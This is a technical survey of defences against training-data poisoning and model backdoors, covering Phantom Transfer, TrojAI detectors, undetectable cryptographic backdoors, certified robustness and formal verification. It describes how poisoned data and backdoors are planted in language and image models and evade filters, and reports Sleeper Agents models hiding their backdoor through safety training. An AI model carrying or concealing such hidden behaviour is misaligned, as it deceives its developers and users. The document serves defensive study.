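In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created poisoned training data with no visible sign of tampering. They instructed one language model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to thousands of everyday requests. They then deleted every answer that referred to the target, even indirectly. The remaining answers looked harmless, for example a temperature conversion. But other models fine-tuned on them, including models from a different company, also came to favour the target.

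They tested 11 defences on the data and gave some of them far more information than a real defender would have. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for its favourite religion, leader or country, after training on data from three treatments. After training on clean data, it almost never named the target.

| Target | 10% of examples removed at random | Filter with a full description of the attack | Every answer reworded by another model |
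|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Each figure comes from 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Rewording weakened the effect for all four targets but did not remove it for any of them. The main filters flagged fewer than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as they flagged by mistake in clean data. Two of these filters caught every example of an older attack that inserted an odd word, so they can detect some kinds of poisoning. Another defence, a classifier trained on real examples of the poison, completely stopped the Stalin version in a smaller model but failed against the other three.

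By default, though, every example in these datasets was poisoned. An attacker who can add a few hundred documents to a large collection could not do this, but a company that sells a complete dataset could, and developers often train on answers written by another model. The effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Adding clean data therefore helps against Phantom Transfer but not against a backdoor like the gibberish one, so a provider needs to limit both the number and the share of untrusted examples.

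Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, replied with a method that examines the dataset as a whole. They convert each answer into numbers, subtract the numbers for a clean model's answer to the same request, and average the differences across the dataset. Then they look for the words closest to that average. For a dataset biased towards Catholicism, those words included "spirituality" and "religion".

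Averaging works because random differences between answers cancel out while a consistent bias remains. Suppose the bias shifts each answer by a hundredth of the normal variation between answers. No filter could detect that in a single example. Over 52,000 examples, the size of the largest Phantom Transfer datasets, the random variation in the average shrinks by a factor of √52,000, or about 228, so the bias is more than twice as large as the noise. If only a tenth of the examples are poisoned, the average shift is a tenth as large and too small to distinguish from the noise.

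Jürß and Liò's results depended on whether they knew which model had written the answers. When they did, a word related to the bias appeared among the 20 closest words in 97% of cases, with false matches in 7%, compared with 57% and 11% when they didn't. They tested only fully poisoned datasets with a single bias each, and the closest words often revealed the general subject but not the exact target.

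In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look at the changes that training makes inside the model. They fine-tune the same model separately on several datasets from one suspect source. Each dataset teaches a different task, so a change that appears every time may be a hidden trait. The method recovered hidden preferences for particular animals without prior knowledge of them. However, those experiments used the same underlying model to write the data and to learn from it, and Phantom Transfer doesn't need that. The method also always returns some common change, so a person still has to work out whether it is a trait or a useful skill.

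The effect of poisoned data also depends on the training method. Many developers save money with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that Phantom Transfer had a strong effect with LoRA but only a weak one when training changed all the parameters. A provider could therefore get the wrong result if it runs its planted-poison test with one method and trains its product with the other.

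## A pre-trained model from an outside supplier: looking for backdoors

Suppose the provider of the X-ray model downloads a pre-trained image network from a public website and adapts it to X-rays. The supplier has published the network's parameters but not its training data, so the provider can only inspect the network and ask the supplier for evidence of how it was made.

### Two meanings of model poisoning

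Article 15 of the AI Act counts any manipulation of a pre-trained component as model poisoning, whatever the method, but researchers usually classify attacks by method. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish data poisoning from "model weight poisoning", in which the attacker changes a model's parameters directly. If someone slipped poisoned images into the supplier's training data, researchers would call it data poisoning, but for the provider who downloads the resulting network, it is model poisoning under the Act. A provider looking for relevant research therefore has to search for both terms.

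An attacker can need very little data to add a backdoor by changing a model's parameters directly. Reese and colleagues describe an attack that edited language models using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. The backdoors often worked nearly 100% of the time, and performance on ordinary inputs hardly changed. An attacker could also download a popular model, add a backdoor and upload it again under a similar name.

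### Four ways to inspect a model

Trigger reconstruction starts with ordinary images and uses gradients to search for a possible trigger, a single pattern that pushes many different images into the same class. If a very small pattern is enough for one class, that class may be the attacker's target. The provider can then add the pattern to new images and check whether the model puts them in that class too. But many versions of this method are designed for triggers that are small patches, so they can miss one that changes the whole image, such as a sepia tint.

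Weight analysis examines the parameters without running the model. The inspector calculates statistics for each layer, such as the average and largest weights, and gives them to a classifier trained on models known to be clean or backdoored. A simpler version adds up the final-layer weights for each class. If a trigger can send any image to one class, an unusually wide range of features has to count towards that class, so its total often stands out. This version needs several classes to compare, so the provider should run it before replacing the network's final layer with one for "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Weight analysis is fast, but it doesn't produce a trigger that anyone can check.

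Activations are the numbers that a model calculates internally for each input. Given some inputs that set off a backdoor and some that don't, an inspector can build a simple detector called a linear probe:

score(x) = (μ₁ − μ₀) · h(x)

Here h(x) is the list of activations for input x, μ₁ is the average list for inputs that set off the backdoor, and μ₀ is the average for the rest. A high score means x resembles the inputs that set off the backdoor. In tests on 40 language models, the best probe for each backdoor had a median AUC of 0.993. However, a provider who doesn't know the trigger has no examples to calculate μ₁ from. Reese and colleagues also report an attempt to find a backdoor without such examples by splitting activations into thousands of separate features, but the results were inconclusive.

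The inspector can also compare the model with a trusted one. Many published models are fine-tuned from a well-known base model, and fine-tuning usually changes the parameters only slightly, so suspicious changes are easier to spot than in a model trained from scratch. This comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, because both models would contain it.

### The TrojAI tests

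IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop and test methods for finding backdoors. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, which the programme calls trojans. The models performed tasks such as classifying images, answering questions and detecting malware.

The early image models learned to recognise traffic signs placed on photographs of streets. To create a backdoor, the builders added a coloured polygon to some signs and changed those signs' labels. They also put polygons on other types of sign without changing the labels, so that the model would learn to react only to the intended combination of polygon and sign. Later triggers worked only in a certain colour or position, or changed the colours of the whole image.

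Research teams received some of the models to develop their detectors. NIST kept the others on its own computers and ran the teams' software there without internet access, so the teams could not examine the test models by hand.

Each detector gave a probability that a model contained a backdoor. NIST first used a metric that heavily penalised confident mistakes, and teams spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities to avoid the penalty. NIST later switched to the AUC, which here is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one.

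The table shows some of the results. The weight analysis figures come from one team's method, and the trigger reconstruction figures are the best that Reese and colleagues list for each test.

| Models tested | AUC, weight analysis | AUC, trigger reconstruction and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, 2020–21 (four tests) | – | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
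| Question answering, 2023 | 0.95 | – |
| Android malware detection, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic detection, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, 2024 | – | 1.00 |

A detector with an AUC of 0.91 can still miss many backdoored models. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal curves of equal width, it catches only about 60% of backdoored models when it wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. To catch 90% at the same false alarm rate, it would need an AUC of about 0.98.

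The perfect result for language models comes from a test set of only 12 models. If six of them were clean, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 39%. The backdoors were also fairly simple, with a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response, and NIST included only those that worked more than 95% of the time. The four detectors with perfect scores were later tried on models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case did about as well as guessing. Results for question answering were better, with a median AUC loss of less than 0.05 on weaker backdoors. Weak backdoors still matter because an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need one that works every time.

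Many detectors also did much worse on models from other test rounds, even when the task was still image classification. A provider therefore can't assume that a published AUC applies to its own type of model.

Some clean models had what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are shortcuts learned from ordinary training data. For example, a network that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise them. These shortcuts caused many false alarms. But if a small pattern can make the X-ray model miss pneumonia, the provider has to deal with it whether or not anyone planted it.

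Reese and colleagues conclude that backdoors can be detected, but that the methods need considerable rework for each new type of model. They are much more pessimistic about large language models, where a trigger could be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The perfect score is consistent with this, since the backdoors in that test used fixed phrases.

### Language models poisoned without a trigger

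Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase to reconstruct. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studied models that insert an attacker's content whenever they perform a particular task. One of these models mentioned Guatemala in 87% of its short poems. An attacker could similarly make a hospital assistant recommend one company's drug whenever it writes a discharge letter.

They fine-tuned 216 such models, half based on Llama-3.1-8B and half on Qwen2.5-7B, using 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones. Their detection method compares a suspect model with its base model in two steps:

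1. Give both models the same prompts for 141 tasks, measure how much their predictions of the next word differ, and select the three tasks with the largest differences.
2. Generate answers to these tasks from both models, and look for new words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the suspect model's answers but in none of the base model's.

The method identified the poisoned task in 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models. It worked much better against strong attacks. It identified the task in 45 of the 53 Llama models where the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers to the poisoned task, compared with only 11 of the other 55.

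It also flagged one of 30 clean models, so the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 15%. Selecting only three tasks keeps this rate down. When Sun and colleagues applied the second step to all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because ordinary fine-tuning also introduces new phrases.

When the poisoned task was missing from the method's list of tasks, 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models passed as clean. A provider could reduce this risk by basing its list on the system's intended purpose, such as writing discharge letters or answering questions about doses. An attacker can also avoid detection by varying the wording. In one attack, the planted content alternated between five names, and no single name appeared often enough to raise an alarm.

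Sun and colleagues tried two alternatives. The first, a trigger-reconstruction method that Bullwinkel and co-authors published in 2026, flagged two of four models with a real trigger phrase, but none of 18 models poisoned without one. The second, comparing a model's internal activations with those of its base model, ranked the poisoned task in the top three for at most 29 of 108 models, while comparing next-word predictions did so for 73. Comparing activations identified the task in all 108 models when the researchers also had clean models fine-tuned on the same task, but a provider will rarely have these.

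### Why most alarms could be false

In TrojAI, about half of all the models had backdoors. Among models that people download, the share is unknown but presumably much lower. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 is poisoned, and that a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, the numbers would be:

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
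| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are true. If half of the models were poisoned, as in TrojAI, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be true. The AUC would be the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common poisoning is.

The detector is still useful. A model that passes has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of being poisoned, down from 1 in 1,000 before the test. An alarm raises the chance from 0.1% to 1.8%, which is enough to justify a closer look but not to accuse the supplier.

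For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. By the rule of three, a tester would need to check more than 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm to show a rate that low, and the *Localize-and-Detect* study had only 30.

A second detector can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, both detectors would flag 81 of the 100 poisoned models and about 250 clean ones, so about a quarter of the models flagged by both would be poisoned. The improvement will probably be smaller in practice, because a natural shortcut can trigger false alarms in both detectors. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as a comparison with the base model or the supplier's training records.

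### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that some backdoors are undetectable in a mathematical sense. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company adds a backdoor and sells customers a service that tells them how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, to get their loan approved.

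"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two ways to plant a backdoor. The first can add one to any classifier by hiding a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the input contains a valid signature, the model's answer changes. A buyer who can only submit inputs and read the answers has no efficient way to find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. This guarantee doesn't cover a buyer who examines the model's parameters, because the hidden check might be visible there.

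The other construction remains undetectable even if the buyer sees all the parameters and training data. It works for certain training methods that begin by drawing random numbers. The company uses the correct data and otherwise follows the method, but replaces the random numbers with specially chosen ones that look random. To tell the difference, the buyer would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

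Inspection is still useful, because the proof shows only that some backdoors can escape every efficient test, and TrojAI's detectors found many. The stronger construction covers two fairly simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods. Both constructions also require the attacker to control the training or the finished model, so someone who can only add poisoned examples to the supplier's data couldn't use them.

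*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of poisoned examples. If those examples are enough to teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Experiments on four language models agreed with this. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was hard.

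Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender also needs examples of triggers, which a provider would usually have only after an attack. The provider could then use them to build a filter against similar inputs.

The provider may also be able to weaken a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, which can disrupt a trigger if the provider knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. But an attacker who knows about the noise can design a trigger to withstand it. The supplier could also prove mathematically that it trained the model correctly, using random numbers that the provider supplied or that several independent parties generated together. Such a proof requires much more computation than the training itself.

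A provider that gets a model from an untrusted supplier shouldn't claim that the model contains no backdoor. It can say which inspections it carried out, how well they detect known kinds of backdoor, and that they found none.

### Does further training remove a backdoor?

The provider will retrain the downloaded network on X-rays anyway, but early experiments on image classifiers showed that backdoors can survive such retraining. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoors can be made to survive further training by gradient descent, the standard method.

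Safety training has also failed to remove backdoors from language models. Reese and colleagues describe *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study of models that behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws into code when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour persisted through fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and training on prompts designed to provoke it. This last method sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models.

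A known backdoor, such as the hidden switch to German, can be much easier to weaken, but a provider usually won't know which behaviour to correct.

TrojAI added tests of removal methods in 2024. Some of these methods retrain the model on clean data or delete suspicious parts of the network. NIST scored them by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (reduction in attack success rate / original attack success rate) × (accuracy afterwards / original accuracy)

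Suppose a treatment cuts a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 10% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%. The treatment's fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A treatment that cuts the success rate to 19% without reducing accuracy also scores 0.81, so a test report should give the changes in success rate and accuracy separately.

One method scored 0.94 on image classifiers by using 300 reference images to correct the network's activations. Results for language models were much worse. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry scored 0.52, and the backdoors still worked 66% of the time on average. Another entry reduced this to 41%, but the models' score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell to 25%, about the same as guessing.

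A provider can't calculate fidelity for an unknown backdoor, because it can't measure the backdoor's success rate without the trigger. It can instead plant harmless backdoors in copies of the downloaded model, apply the treatment and measure how many remain. This shows how well the treatment works on backdoors of that kind, but an attacker's backdoor might be harder to remove. If the downloaded model had no backdoor, the treatment may reduce its accuracy without any benefit. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem.

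### Evidence about the supplier

Inspection leaves enough doubt that the provider also needs evidence of where the model came from and who could have changed it.

A supplier can digitally sign a model file by calculating a hash of it and signing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This check detects changes made to the file on a download site and modified copies uploaded under a similar name, as long as the provider has the real supplier's public key from a reliable source. It can't detect a backdoor that was already in the file when the supplier signed it.

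A supplier attestation is a signed statement of how the supplier made the model. It could list the sources of the training data, the base model, the people who could change the data or parameters, and the tests for backdoors. The provider should ask for verifiable details, such as hashes of the datasets and of saved intermediate versions of the model. A statement that covers only the data and the training program would miss the undetectable backdoor that depends on tampered random numbers.

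A component inventory lists every model, dataset and software library in a product, with its version, source and hash. It saves time once someone discovers a problem, though it doesn't prevent poisoning. If researchers find a backdoor in a public image network, the X-ray provider can check within minutes which of its products contain that version and which hospitals use them. The inventory should also include the base model behind each fine-tuned one, since the fine-tuned model may have inherited a backdoor from it.

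| Evidence | What it supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Signed file | The file is the one that the key holder released | A backdoor added before signing |
| Supplier attestation | The supplier has made specific claims that others can check | False claims, or poisoning that the supplier missed |
| Component inventory | The provider can find every affected product | A backdoor that nobody has discovered |
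| Inspection | The stated methods found no backdoor | Weak, unusual or undetectable backdoors |

The European standard EN 304 223, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles run from design to disposal. Four are particularly relevant to a downloaded model: identify, track and protect assets; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; and carry out appropriate testing and evaluation. The standard assigns primary responsibility for each principle to particular groups in the supply chain, and a separate document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess compliance.

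EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it doesn't create a presumption that the X-ray system meets Article 15. It is also a general baseline, only 16 pages long. The provider can still use it to organise its requests to suppliers, and could write those requests into the purchase contract. For a fine-tuned model, the requests should include a signed copy of the base model, which the provider needs for the comparison that *Localize-and-Detect* relies on.

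## Mathematical guarantees against altered inputs and poisoned records

Attack tests and backdoor inspections can miss weaknesses that a better tester would have found. A certificate rules out every attack within a stated limit, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Most certificates that work for large models rely on voting. The provider collects many votes on each X-ray, either by running one model on noisy copies of the image or by running separately trained models, and proves that an attacker within the limit can't change enough votes to alter the result.

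### Noisy copies of an X-ray

Randomized smoothing protects against altered inputs. The system adds random noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. A small malicious change makes little difference to copies that already contain much larger random changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large a change the vote can withstand. With their settings, the provider would certify one X-ray like this:

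1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common diagnosis as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate diagnosis.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets that diagnosis. The method allows a 0.1% chance that the true probability is below p.
4. If p is above one half, calculate the certified radius R. Otherwise, give no answer.

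The radius is:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. R limits the overall length of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the diagnosis "pneumonia". Then p is about 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, and R is about 1.16. No change shorter than that can alter the majority diagnosis.

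The formula comes from the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those that give the leading answer with probability p. Its boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. After a change of length d, this classifier gives the leading answer with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a change of length 1 lowers this from 99% to about 63%, which is still a majority, and a change of length 1.16 lowers it to 50%. Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's size or design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that a tester who knows only p cannot guarantee a larger radius.

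The 0.1% error chance applies to each image. If the provider certifies 10,000 X-rays, it should expect up to ten false certificates.

### How small the certified changes are

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker spreads a change of length 1.16 evenly over all of them, each value moves by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is roughly three quarters of one brightness level on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A change that moved every value by one full level would fall outside the guarantee.

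The attacker can also concentrate the change, such as by moving 100 values by about 30 levels each. But turning a 10 × 10 pixel square from black to white is a change of length 17, about 15 times the limit. The certificate therefore wouldn't cover stickers or the small white squares used as triggers in backdoor experiments.

More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet:

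| Length of change | Noise (σ) | Accuracy on ordinary images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 12% |

The 4/255 limit on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard allows changes of length up to 6.1, twice the largest in the table. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius is about 3.8σ, so certifying that limit this way would require a σ of at least 1.6. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later refinements, such as adversarially training the underlying model to get larger radii and using other kinds of noise to certify regions of a different shape.

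X-rays usually have more pixels than these images. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise before their content disappears, so the radius can grow with the resolution. But the number of pixel values grows too, so the change allowed per value stays about the same. A faint sign of pneumonia may also disappear under noise that leaves a photograph of a dog recognisable.

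Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card, so 10,000 images would have taken almost 13 days. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500. Predicting without a certificate is much faster, because 100 noisy copies are often enough and take 0.15 seconds. With 100 copies, the system gave no answer for 12% of images, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can cause these non-answers with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius. If the X-ray system refers these cases to a radiologist, the attacker could overload the radiologist.

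The guarantee covers only the smoothed model, which decides by vote. A provider that certifies this model but sells the underlying network to save computing time has no certificate for its product. The provider also has to declare the smoothed model's accuracy, which is likely to be lower than the underlying network's.

### Certified wrong

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. A model that always answers "no pneumonia" gets the largest possible radius for every X-ray, because it gives the same answer for every noisy copy. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, 90% of its answers would be both correct and certified.

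An attacker can alter an image so that the classifier's wrong answer has a large certified radius. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) rates attacks on smoothed classifiers as stronger when this radius is larger. The original image's certificate still holds, because the altered image lies outside the original radius. But a hospital that treated a large radius as a sign of a reliable diagnosis would trust the attacker's image more than many genuine ones.

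A test report should therefore count an image only if the answer is both correct and certified, as in the last column of the table, and should give separate results for patients with and without pneumonia. In daily use, nobody knows the right diagnosis in advance, so a certificate for a new patient can't confirm that the answer is correct.

### A thousand separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, defend against poisoned training data by dividing the training records among many models, training each model only on its own records, and having the models vote on every new input.

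If an attacker inserts or deletes one record, only one model is affected. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. Suppose 1,000 models vote 700 to 300 for "pneumonia". The lead is 400, so it takes 200 changed records to produce a tie. For a lead of L votes, the certificate is:

- L/2 records, rounded down, if the leading answer wins ties
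- (L − 1)/2 records, rounded down, if the runner-up wins ties

The 700 to 300 vote therefore withstands 200 or 199 insertions and deletions, depending on how ties are broken. Withstanding 250, the number of documents that was enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, would require a lead of about 500 votes, for example 750 to 250. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so a certificate against 250 altered records would require all 1,000 models to agree.

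The certificate doesn't require clean data to start with. If an attacker has already inserted 150 poisoned records into the provider's data, the answer that won 700 to 300 would still have won without them.

The voting defence can also cover backdoors. When an X-ray contains a trigger, the models vote on it like any other image, and the winning answer's lead shows how many poisoned records it would take to change the result. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not work on models trained without poisoned data, so a sticker that fools those models would get past this defence.

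For the guarantee to hold, the rule that assigns a record to a model may use only that record's content. If the provider instead gave every thousandth record in a list to the same model, inserting one record near the top would move all the later ones to different models. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort each model's records and fix its random starting values.

The models must not share anything computed from the whole dataset. Levine and Feizi found such a mistake in an earlier program they reused. It adjusted the brightness of all images using averages from the full training set, so one poisoned image could have affected every model. They calculated the averages separately for each model instead. An X-ray provider that tunes its settings on the combined data could easily make a similar mistake.

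### The price in accuracy

With 1,000 models, each learns from a thousandth of the data. The table shows how this affected accuracy in Levine and Feizi's experiments. The last column gives the number of inserted or deleted records at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Records withstood |
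|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

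Digits are easy enough to learn from 20 to 50 examples per model. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, the best result was a certificate against nine altered records, or 0.018% of the training set, at only 70% accuracy. Adding more models made both figures worse, because weak models disagree, which shrinks the winning label's lead in the vote. X-rays are probably closer in difficulty to the photographs than to the digits. If a provider divided 100,000 X-rays among 1,000 models and one patient in ten had pneumonia, each model would train on about ten pneumonia cases.

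Training takes less time than one might expect because each model has little to learn. On one graphics card, the 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total and the 1,000 models took five hours. Prediction is the larger computational burden because every prediction requires running all the models.

Accuracy is much better if the provider can trust the images and only the labels might be poisoned. All the models can then share what they learn from the unlabelled images, and each needs its own records only for the labels. With 1,000 models, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and withstood 392 changed labels. It would suit a provider that receives images directly from the scanners while hospital staff enter the diagnoses, but it offers no guarantee against an insider who adds X-rays.

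*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later strengthened the certificates somewhat by reusing each record in several models according to a fixed pattern. Further gains may be limited. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the individual models learn from as few examples as possible. A provider that wants a larger certificate could therefore look for models that need less data.

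### Certificates for generated text

A classifier picks one answer from a short list, but a language model produces a long series of tokens, each dependent on the ones before it. Changing the first word can change everything after it, even if the meaning stays the same. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore distinguish stability, a guarantee that poisoning can't change any token, from validity, a guarantee that it can't make the model produce a particular harmful text.

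A validity certificate can be much larger than a stability certificate for the same vote. Suppose 20 models vote on the next word in a hospital assistant's answer. Twelve vote for "five", seven for "six" and one for "four", and the harmful word "fifty" gets no votes. Three changed records could turn the answer into "six". An attacker would need to change seven records to make "fifty" win, taking six votes from "five" and one from "six".

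Ghitu and Wicker's largest experiment tested AI agents that choose which software tool to use. They split 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter language model and fine-tuned each copy on 100 of them. For the median test request, an attacker would have to insert or delete at least 249 examples, 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid tool call. This guaranteed minimum, called a certificate, can be at most about 250 with 500 models, so the copies nearly always agreed. They chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Calls to the wrong tool can also have large certificates.

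Training all 500 copies took less than two hours on one graphics card, but answering a request took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would cut the time back to 0.3 seconds but would require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

For longer text, the guarantees are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies of each of three small language models on human preference data (records of which of two answers people prefer). The table shows the average number of tokens they could guarantee.

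| Guarantee | 1 changed record | 5 changed records | 9 changed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No token changes | 6 | 1–2 | Under 1 |
| No token changes, with a run-off vote between the top two | 8 | 3–5 | 1 |
| A stated harmful text does not appear | 20–25 | 18–22 | 8–9 |
| The same, averaged over 100 prompts that the attacker must corrupt together | 26–27 | 24–25 | 21–23 |

Twenty-five tokens is about one or two sentences. The last row looks best because the attacker has to spread the same nine records over 100 prompts. Its guarantee applies to the group, so an attacker who cares about only one prompt can use all nine records on that prompt. The harmful texts were also specific answers from the dataset, so a certificate that rules out one sentence recommending a dangerous dose doesn't rule out the same advice in different words.

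These certificates cover only the data used to adapt a model. The 20 or 500 copies start from the same pre-trained model, so poison in its pretraining data reaches every copy. The hospital assistant's certificate would cover the 20,000 questions and answers its provider collected, but not the language model the provider bought.

Voting may also help beyond the certified limit. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with a published attack, it succeeded up to 49% of the time on single models but less than 6% on the groups of 20. This is a test result rather than a guarantee. The attack wasn't designed to defeat a vote, and an attacker who adapted to the voting might do better.

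### Proving properties of a fixed network

In formal verification, a program called a verifier tries to prove that a finished network behaves correctly for every input in a certain range. This requires neither noise nor voting. Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029, published in 2023, sets out a methodology for formal methods. The draft of Part 3, on statistical testing, presents the two approaches as complementary (ISO, 2025). Formal methods can cover every small variation around one input, while statistical methods can explore a much wider range of conditions.

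Many verifiers calculate upper and lower limits for each part of a network, layer by layer. For example, a tiny network might take an input x between −1 and 1, compute max(0, x) in one unit and max(0, −x) in another, and output their sum. Each unit can produce values from 0 to 1, so adding their upper limits gives 2, but the output never exceeds 1 because the two units are never positive at the same time. The verifier can prove this tighter limit by splitting the input range at zero, so that only one unit is active in each half. Larger networks can require an enormous number of such splits.

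Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track with either a proof or a counterexample. Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8, came second.

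Most of the networks in the competition have between a few hundred and a few million parameters. The largest image classifier has 138 million, but some of its verification problems involve changing only one pixel. The two image classifiers based on transformers, the design behind today's language models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and their developers simplified them to make verification easier.

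One set of problems comes from networks specially trained to be easy to certify. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

| Limit per pixel value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
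| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At 2/255, the true robust accuracy of the wide network is between 60.3% and 74.6%, because the network may or may not be robust on the undecided images. For the standard network, it is between 66.0% and 72.6%, so the test can't show which network is more robust. Across all six networks in the set, the undecided cases alone took about 35 days of computing time.

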